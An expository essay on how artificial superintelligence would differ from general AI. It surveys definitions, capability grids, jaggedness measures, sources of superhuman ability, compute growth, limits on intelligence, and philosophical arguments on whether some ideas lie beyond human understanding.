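# How artificial superintelligence would differ from artificial general intelligence: problems beyond human understanding and the pace of new technology

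## What AGI and ASI mean, and what is claimed about the difference

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at about the human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed test, and whether anyone has already built an AGI, or even an ASI, depends on the definition used. There is more agreement about how the two would differ. The usual claim is that ASI would solve problems that people cannot solve, produce results that people cannot understand, and bring new technology much faster. These claims are hard to test while the terms are loosely defined.

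### Definitions of AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, where it meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. After 2001, computer scientists adopted a simpler meaning popularized by Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In this sense, AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

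OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because economists already know how to measure economic value. Morris and colleagues see two drawbacks. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional insight or artistic invention, have no clear price. Law or custom may also keep a system out of the workplace for years after it becomes able to do a job, so measuring its economic effect would reveal the ability late. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for work. OpenAI now relies less on the term AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which compares the charter with the principles the company published that year.

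Other researchers define AGI by comparison with particular people. A 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human cognition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a much more demanding definition in its sample, under which an AI counts as AGI only if it performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Many writers would call that system an ASI.

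Forecasts for AGI differ by decades depending on what the term is taken to mean. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare two questions from one large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People who say "AGI" may mean either, though part of the 69-year gap comes from deployment rather than ability. Forecasters also disagree for reasons other than definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, with the same training and data, reach very different conclusions.

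### A scale with two dimensions

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, use a grid instead of a single threshold for AGI. Its two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Their examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | A narrow system | A general system |
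|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | a calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none yet |
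| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet; this cell is ASI |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT was at Level 1 in 2023, although it already wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2, because its mathematics and factual accuracy were worse.

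Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition of AGI with Level 2 on the grid and OpenAI's with Level 4. So when two people say that AGI is five years away, one may mean a system as good as the median practitioner and the other a system as good as the top 1%.

The grid defines performance much more precisely than generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid can only classify a system as narrow or general. Morris and colleagues also decline to say which tasks a general system must master, or what share of them, though they guess that the share is very high and probably below 100%. No later answer has been generally accepted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, finds that existing tests still miss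 much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Where superintelligence would begin

Most later writers on superintelligence start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom leaves open how such an intellect would work, and distinguishes between thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better.

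That still leaves "greatly" and "human" to define, since outperforming any one person is different from outperforming people who work together. Level 5 on the grid compares a system with individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, again including Legg, sets a much higher bar.

Their AGI is a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Level 2. The match is loose, because Level 2 refers to the median skilled adult, and the median human cannot program a computer or read an X-ray at all. Their ASI has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology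 and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work within about a year, and being able to do so in nearly any field.

Limiting the human team to the tools of 2010 sets a fixed standard for "better than humans", though the date itself looks arbitrary. Without a cutoff, the standard would rise as better tools made people more capable. If humans could use any technology they can invent, they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. The authors judge that ten years with the tools of 2010 would not be enough to do this. The cutoff also denies the human team the AI assistants that experts have since taken up, so a system could pass this threshold and still have a smaller lead over a well-equipped team of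 today.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually identically whether it works alone or alongside a large group of people, because people then no longer add anything. A chess engine would meet this standard for chess once a grandmaster's advice stopped improving its play. Across all fields, the standard could be much harder to meet than the first one, because people who work with AI may keep contributing long after the AI alone outperforms unaided experts. Genewein and colleagues keep the first definition, partly because the name "human obsolescence" could mislead readers. Even a system that gained nothing from human thought would need people to decide which of its products were useful or worthwhile.

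Nobody can run this contest, because it would require a research field sealed off in 2010. The threshold is meant to give a sense of scale, and Genewein and colleagues don't insist on its exact position because they treat intelligence as a continuum. They measure it with the Legg-Hutter score, developed by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. AGI and ASI are two regions on this scale, with a wide range between them. A system at expert level in every field at once, and above it in none, would fall within that range, though Genewein and colleagues grant that it could arguably be called a superintelligence already.

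### Jagged ability, and the claim that superintelligence is already here

The ability of real systems is jagged, meaning that it is above the human level on some tasks and below it on others, in a pattern that people find hard to predict. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score, then divides by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores). The result, capped at 3 in either direction, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. A model scores 0 if it beats people by the same margin on every task or trails them by the same margin on every task.

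The worked example is meant as an illustration and uses only two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the average, in about the top 3% of strong competitors. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it solved 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. These two results give it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, which lowers the index to 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the puzzles. I would not conclude much from two tests, especially since the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline does not. But the example does show how a model can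 be far ahead of people on one task while well behind them on another.

Uneven ability across tasks blurs the line between AGI and ASI. If AGI means reaching the human level on most tasks, a system will pass that level on its strongest tasks long before it reaches it on its weakest. There may therefore never be a machine that merely matches people at everything. Genewein and colleagues accept that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things.

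Noah Smith, an economist, argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI is already superintelligent. Computers, he says, had superhuman memory and speed decades ago but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise loose patterns, which language models now supply at roughly the human level. He thinks the combination surpasses any person because it can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, has expertise in every subject at once and works without rest. He answers the objection that AI still fails at things people find easy by arguing that human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit tells sounds apart better than he does, yet nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence. He thinks AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at taste, intuition and judgement, but he would still call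 it superintelligent.

On the definitions above, it is one. A system that only equals people in judgement has not exceeded them in virtually all domains, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. The argument from rabbits also conflicts with the baseline that Morris, Altman and colleagues use, which is the human profile of strengths and weaknesses. They track how far a system departs from that profile, so one with the same peaks and dips as people would count as smooth. For AGI, the level of a system's weakest abilities matters most. A system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before brilliant mathematical skill has much effect on the world. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies the same idea by combining ten scores with a geometric mean, which gives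 a lower result when the scores are uneven. For two equally weighted scores of 1.0 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 and the geometric mean is 0.32.

Some of this is a disagreement about a word, and Smith is entitled to use it his way. The rest is about what AI's weak spots prevent it from doing. Smith himself says that AI would still need lasting autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI before it could take control of the planet. Those are all weak spots. On the other side, Morris, Altman and colleagues concede that systems with very uneven abilities could transform society well before their weakest abilities reach the human level. I think how much the weak spots matter depends on the job. One very strong ability may be enough to solve a single hard problem, but carrying an invention from idea to factory takes many different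 skills in sequence, and a missing one holds up the rest until a person supplies it.

### Reach, comprehension and pace

That difference is a reason to separate the popular picture of ASI into three claims. *Reach* is the claim that ASI would solve problems people cannot. *Comprehension* is the claim that people would be unable to understand its results. *Pace* is the claim that new technology would come much faster. DeepMind's threshold includes reach and some speed. None of the definitions includes comprehension. They all describe what a system achieves, while whether people could follow its work depends as much on the people as on the machine.

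The word "cannot" needs care when describing reach, because a problem that nobody has solved may be one that nobody has seriously tried. Smith makes this point about many of the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI tools have begun to settle. The team of experts from 2010 provides a standard for what people could not do even with a determined effort. In a weaker sense, AI has already shown reach without the other two. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) that an AI system found after human specialists had missed them. Anyone who knows the algebra can check such an algorithm by expanding its multiplications and additions, and finding one does not by itself speed up the rest of technology.

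A machine can be hard to understand even when it does nothing beyond human ability. A neural network that reads handwritten postcodes does a task that postal clerks can do, and it need not speed up invention. But its training produces a mass of numerical settings, and no one can read through them and say why it took a particular scrawl for a 7. A machine with no intelligence can also help solve a problem that people could not, in a way they cannot follow. The four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ, went unproved until the 1970s. Then, as Noahpinion recounts, some mathematicians worked out that a computer could settle it by checking a very large number of cases.

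People can sometimes verify a result they don't understand, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given 300-digit number may take longer than anyone can wait, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a moment. Mathematicians can check a proof mechanically with a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. They could therefore accept a machine's proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis before any of them had understood it.

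New technology can also arrive faster without AI solving problems beyond human ability or producing results people can't understand. One of the 2026 examples in Genewein and colleagues is the conversion of Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Programmers could have done the same work more slowly, and they can read the result. A large supply of ordinary AGI might speed up much of engineering in this way without any superintelligence. It is just as possible that superintelligence would bring little increase in pace, since the factor of ten in DeepMind's threshold applies only to the task itself and not to later steps. An ASI might finish the thinking behind a new drug in a tenth of the time, but patients would still wait nearly as long for it if the clinical trials took as many years as before.

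## Where ability beyond the human level would come from

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence correspond to three possible sources of extra ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, roughly as people think better than other animals. Speed and numbers are easy to picture because they are more of something that already exists, but quality is harder to define and may turn out to be just a result of the other two.

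An AI system is a program whose complete state engineers can read, store and write. Genewein and colleagues derive most of the advantages of digital minds from this. Operators can move the system to a faster computer, pause it for a year, or copy it along with everything it has learned. It can take in several books in seconds and keep far more in working memory than a person can. These advantages grow as computers improve, while the human brain changes little. Brains may remain more energy-efficient, because analogue computation could in principle need less power than digital computation.

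### Thinking faster

A researcher whose mind ran 100 times faster than normal, and who kept ordinary hours, would do 100 months of work in a calendar month. That is eight years and four months, long enough for a doctorate and a first research post. A program doesn't need sleep or weekends, so at the same speed it would work 72,000 hours in a 30-day month. A person who works 1,800 hours a year would need 40 years to work that many hours.

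Most of the gain disappears once the work depends on anything that runs at normal speed. A one-hour meeting with an ordinary colleague would feel to the researcher like 100 hours. Suppose she used to spend a tenth of her time waiting for colleagues, deliveries or experiments. A project that once took 100 days would now take 10 days of waiting and 0.9 days of thinking, so she would finish it only about nine times faster.

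The value of extra thinking time also depends on how well the thinker uses it. Someone who spends eight years on a problem learns from the failures of the early years. Current AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps, seem to learn much less this way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each agent an Elo rating, as in chess, by comparing the work it has produced after different numbers of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). A baseline system that makes many independent attempts gains the same number of points each time its computing budget doubles. After an early phase, the agents improved no faster than this. A hundredfold increase in speed amounts to fewer than seven doublings, so it would help such an agent much less than eight years of work would help a person. Dividing the budget among several parallel sessions helped more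 as the budget grew.

### Thinking in greater numbers

Training a human expert takes decades, and she can pass on what she knows only by teaching. Once an AI system has learned a job, its owner can run a thousand copies that already know it. The copies can also keep learning together. During training, each experience produces small corrections to a model's numerical settings, and copies with identical settings can average their corrections so that each learns from the experience of all of them. Sharing has limits, since a record of another agent's choices may not reveal enough about cause and effect to teach good decisions. Still, even a cruder memory that condenses a team's past experience seems to help. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that teams using one performed better, with fewer tokens, than teams using two other memory designs.

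Adding more AI agents to a group can improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, making 260 combinations of model, team and task. Every team had the same tools and total computing budget as the lone agent. On financial analysis, a team under a coordinator scored 0.631, 80.8% higher than the lone agent's 0.349, because its members could follow different lines of research at once. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the lone agent. To build a wall, the lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted it. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every member could already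 see the inventory.

Teams also tended to do worse than a lone agent when the lone agent already got more than about 45% of the tasks right, since there was less to gain and the coordination overhead was the same. That overhead, relative to a lone agent, ranged from 58% for agents that never communicated with each other to 515% for teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These error figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the lone agent's rate.

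Because the computing budgets were equal, the experiment shows when a team uses a given amount of computing better than one agent does. It didn't test adding a thousand agents along with the computing to run them all, which is the case that matters for collective superintelligence.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web applications such as a shop and a library catalogue, and let total token use grow with the team. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. One likely reason for the rise is that *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, or 28 pairs among 8 agents and 496 among 32. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising as teams grew and the test did not measure whether larger teams wrote better software.

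Even if communication took no time or effort, teams could speed up a job only so much, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish it 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one worker would. However many workers there are, they can finish at most ten times as fast if 90% of the job can be shared, and at most twice as fast if half of it can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the speed of teams of agents with this rule's predictions on jobs such as writing a mathematics library. As the law predicts, teams generally gained more speed on jobs that were easier to share, though the gain varied between models.

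Better organisation can avoid some of the losses. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), parallel teams often finish later than a single agent because each worker has to rediscover what the coordinator already knows, and the team then has to reconcile pieces that don't fit together. The paper's system starts every worker as a copy of the coordinator's session, including its memory, and gives them all a common set of conventions in advance. On average, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Human managers can't copy their memories to their staff, so the diminishing returns of human teams may be a poor guide to those of machine teams. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

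Copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them may contribute little new evidence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number keeps growing as the team grows, and in others it levels off. A standard statistical formula shows how low that limit can be. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of *N* answers is worth *N*/(1 + 0.2(*N* − 1)) independent ones. A hundred copies are then worth 4.8 independent answers, and a million are worth just under 5. The problem is much less severe when each copy works on a different part of a large job.

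### How many copies there could be

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make a given amount of computing about 3 times as effective. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly growth factor of 11.25, which they round down to 10.

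Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI system that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. But small differences in the yearly rate compound. Rounding 11.25 down to 10 removes more than two-thirds of the ten-year total, while replacing the 3 for algorithms with a more recent estimate of 6 would raise the total to over 3,000 times 10 billion. Growth in investment is the factor least likely to last, because at 2.5 times a year, investment would increase nearly 10,000-fold in a decade.

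Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment doesn't grow. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. The number of copies would grow more slowly if each newer system needed more computing, or if companies used the gains for research instead of running more models.

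These figures are numbers of copies, and adding copies does not make any one of them smarter. A thousand accountants can audit a thousand firms, but a thousand chess beginners voting on each move would not play as well as a grandmaster. Companies can instead use the extra computing to train a larger model or let a model reason for longer, but the returns can be poor. The philosopher Toby Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing. If computing grew tenfold a year, each halving would take six years. However, usefulness does not rise in fixed proportion as error falls, and a small fall in error may be enough to turn a proof with a gap into a complete one.

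### Thinking better

"Thinking better" could mean learning more from fewer examples, judging better which ideas are worth pursuing, or inventing new concepts. Genewein and colleagues use a classification by Margaret Boden, a creativity researcher, who distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new framework. They class most of AI's achievements so far as combination or exploration, and suggest that creating new frameworks on the scale of relativity or quantum theory may be the hallmark of ASI.

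One argument holds that enough speed and numbers can make up for lower-quality thinking, because any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A lesser mind with enough paper could likewise do in many steps whatever a better mind does in a single step. If thinking is a search through possible ideas and plans, a large enough search will find whatever a clever one finds. History offers some support, because people went from stone tools to quantum theory with much the same brains, by adding people, time and written records. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to ASI.

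Chess shows why this reduction fails in practice. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching one move further ahead by brute force (counting each player's turn as a move) takes 35 times as much work. A computer that is 100 times faster can search barely more than one move further. If the original computer instead had enough judgement to examine only the six most promising moves in each position, the work that used to cover four moves ahead would cover about eight. Searching eight moves ahead through speed alone would require a computer 1.5 million times faster, and that factor grows with every further move. Speed can replace judgement in principle, but on hard problems nobody could build a computer fast enough.

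More computing can also improve a program's judgement. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself. It used the results of its searches to get better at choosing which moves to search next, so a large amount of computing led to better play. But every game of chess ends with a clear result. Few parts of science or engineering give feedback that is as reliable and easy to get, and it is still an open question whether extra computing can produce better thinking in those fields.

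Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, raises a more radical doubt with his "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which holds that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to the concepts in that writing. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concepts of universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If the hypothesis is right, running more and faster copies of a model would only recombine existing ideas. Neil Lawrence, whose work they cite, adds that people had to develop deep abstractions because they exchange information so slowly, and that a machine with much faster input and output may never need to.

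The thought experiment is weak evidence that new concepts require a better kind of mind, because no person alive in 1600 would have reached general relativity either. People needed three centuries of building instruments, measuring things and inventing mathematics, so the example is good evidence that new concepts require time and contact with the world. Genewein and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a collective could go far beyond the human level even if this barrier kept each member near it.

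### A scale with no special place for humans

The Legg-Hutter score, a weighted average over all computable tasks, depends only on how well a mind does, whether it succeeds through speed, numbers or quality. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give this formula for the score of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts 1/1,024 as much.

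Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. Even a simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would fall. They suspect that the brain, which is specialised for information from the human senses, might not score much above some learning algorithms. The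 scale is continuous, and nothing in the mathematics makes the human level a natural stopping point.

Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change the agents' ranking, although Legg and Hutter expect little effect on highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the extra weight given to simpler environments. Legg and Hutter justify that weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A high score might also come largely from tasks that nobody cares about.

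The scale doesn't show how fast real systems will improve. Programs that approximate AIXI get better with more computing, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain. There may be a wide range of ability above the human level, most of which would take too much computing to reach.

### Limits on any intelligence

Even AIXI has to learn from observations, although its method of prediction makes fewer mistakes than any other when averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Real observations are incomplete and imprecise. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring today's conditions grows until the forecast is useless, however intelligent the forecaster is.

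Physics adds other constraints. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. To a mind running 100 times faster than a human one, that delay would feel like nearly seven seconds, so a single fast mind spread across continents would have long pauses between its parts. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), although current chips use far more. Physical laws also limit how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy.

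Some limits are purely mathematical. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms, and the axioms are rich enough for arithmetic, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Other problems have answers that exhaustive search would take too long to find. A delivery driver with 60 stops has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips, too many for any computer to try.

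These limits rule out less than they may seem to. Ordinary software finds excellent routes through thousands of stops without trying every possible route, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs will finish. An ASI could not play provably perfect chess by searching the whole game, but it wouldn't need to do so to beat everyone. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the known limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, but give little help in predicting whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. To rule out such an achievement, a result would have to show that even a good approximate solution is out of reach, and theorists have few such results. For many problems, searching for an approximation may be the only way to learn how good one can be.

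## Whether some ideas lie beyond human understanding

A result can be beyond human understanding in at least three senses. It may be too long for anyone to read. It may depend on concepts nobody has learned yet. Or it may be impossible in principle for humans to understand, no matter how well they are taught or how long they study. Popular claims about superintelligence usually imply the third sense, but nearly all the available evidence concerns the first two.

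A proof can be too long for a person to read even though no single step in it is difficult. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their computer-generated proof fills 200 terabytes. Reading it at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 250,000 years.

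Isaac Newton could have read a page of quantum mechanics in a few minutes, but he would not have understood it, because he did not know what a wave function was and lacked the mathematics to find out. Physics students now learn both in a couple of years. Newton could presumably have done the same with a good teacher, but no teacher could bring a monkey to understand them.

Someone who fails to understand an idea can't tell from that failure whether the idea is beyond human understanding or only needs more study. A mathematician who has spent a month trying to follow a machine's argument, for example, can't tell whether another year would be enough. One person's success would show that the idea can be learned, but repeated failures can't prove that it is beyond human understanding, so that claim has to rest on theory.

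### The case that some ideas are closed

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. He argues that minds are products of biology and differ in their powers as bodies do. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and people grasp things that a monkey cannot. Electrons are real even though monkeys have no concept of them, and there may likewise be true theories that people cannot conceive.

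Many writers compare humans with chimpanzees, close relatives whose brains are about a third the size. Nobody has managed to teach a chimpanzee algebra. If such a modest biological difference puts nearly all of mathematics out of reach, a similar step up from the human brain might make it possible to understand subjects that people never could. But the next step may not be similar. Chimpanzees lack writing and a language in which they can state any thought, and acquiring those may be a change that happens only once.

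McGinn also describes how a mind could recognise a problem it cannot solve. He imagines creatures whose every concept is a copy of something they have perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human concepts worked. They would see water freeze and wood burn, and might wonder why. But the explanation involves atoms, which they cannot perceive and so cannot think about, and physics would always puzzle them.

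McGinn believes that people are in this position over consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain why its activity produces experience, and people can look for it only through introspection or perception. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, while perception shows them the brain only as matter arranged in space, which doesn't seem to account for experience. Scientists can infer things they don't perceive, as when they arrived at the idea of molecules by picturing much smaller versions of ordinary objects, but McGinn argues that this kind of inference adds only what is needed to explain the data. Explaining physical data about the brain will therefore only ever require more physical concepts, never the missing one. He also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experience would reveal what echolocation feels like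 to a bat, a concept people cannot form because they cannot have the experience.

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in the 1970s. As McGinn reports it, human minds are equipped in principle to solve "problems", while "mysteries" systematically escape them, and the causes of human behaviour may be among the mysteries. Chomsky argued from his work on language that children learn to speak quickly because they are born with a strong bias towards languages of a certain kind, and that the same bias would make a sufficiently different language very hard to learn. If people form scientific theories in a similar way, the bias that helps them form some theories may prevent them from forming others.

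Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accept McGinn's definition of cognitive closure but deny that he has shown any case of it. They exclude ignorance that is due to location rather than the human mind. People know nothing about regions beyond the edge of the visible universe, for example, but any other observer on Earth would be equally ignorant. They also distinguish having a true theory from finding it intuitive. McGinn's evidence, they argue, is that every proposed explanation of consciousness leaves people baffled, but a theory can be true and still baffle the people who have it. Quantum mechanics is close to an example, since physicists use it to predict measurements with extraordinary precision but still disagree about what it implies about the world.

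McGinn can reply that his argument about inference concerns how anyone would arrive at the theory, regardless of how it felt to hold it. That reply works only as long as people have to find the theory themselves. McGinn briefly imagines God giving us the missing property, which he thinks would dispel the mystery but treats as impossible. A machine that formed concepts differently from people might be able to do something similar, by producing a theory that people could write down, apply and test even if it never made sense to them.

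McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not solve the problem of consciousness for any creature that still built its concepts of the world from perception and introspection. He distinguishes relative closure, in which some minds can solve a problem that others cannot (people can do arithmetic but armadillos can't), from absolute closure, in which no possible mind can solve it. He would not be surprised if the problem of consciousness turned out to be absolutely closed. In that case an ASI could not solve it either, so the problem would not distinguish an ASI from people.

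### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument, like the one that speed can make up for quality, starts from Alan Turing's discovery that a universal computer can carry out any computation. Brains obey the laws of physics, and Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of a superior mind. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever a universal computer does. Deutsch concludes that a superior mind could surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can add both by building computers. He thinks that claiming something is explicable but beyond human understanding, even with those aids, is little better than appealing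 to the supernatural.

He also uses this idea to explain how people differ from chimpanzees. He thinks universality tends to arrive in one jump, when a system that people developed for a limited purpose turns out to have no limit. For example, Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers because they keep needing new symbols, while ten digits and a rule about position can express any whole number. On this view, people have made such a jump and chimpanzees have not, and there is no further jump to make.

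The weak step in the argument is the one from computing to understanding. If an AI system worked out a theory, a clerk with unlimited time and paper could carry out its program by hand. A language model that uses 100 billion of its numerical settings for each token (a piece of a word) needs about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one. At ten seconds per operation, the clerk would need more than 60,000 years for a single token. She would eventually have the entire explanation on paper without having understood any of it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by describing a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and learns no Chinese. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't.

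Very simple systems can also be universal in Turing's sense. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours, can carry out any computation, but nobody thinks the grid understands what it computes. Deutsch accepts that universal hardware is not sufficient, since he believes today's computers lack the program they would need to create explanations. His best reply is that people, unlike clerks following rules, invent explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and a guess doesn't have to resemble anything the guesser has seen. They also compress what they learn. Schoolchildren now use zero and negative numbers as single ideas, though able mathematicians once struggled with both.

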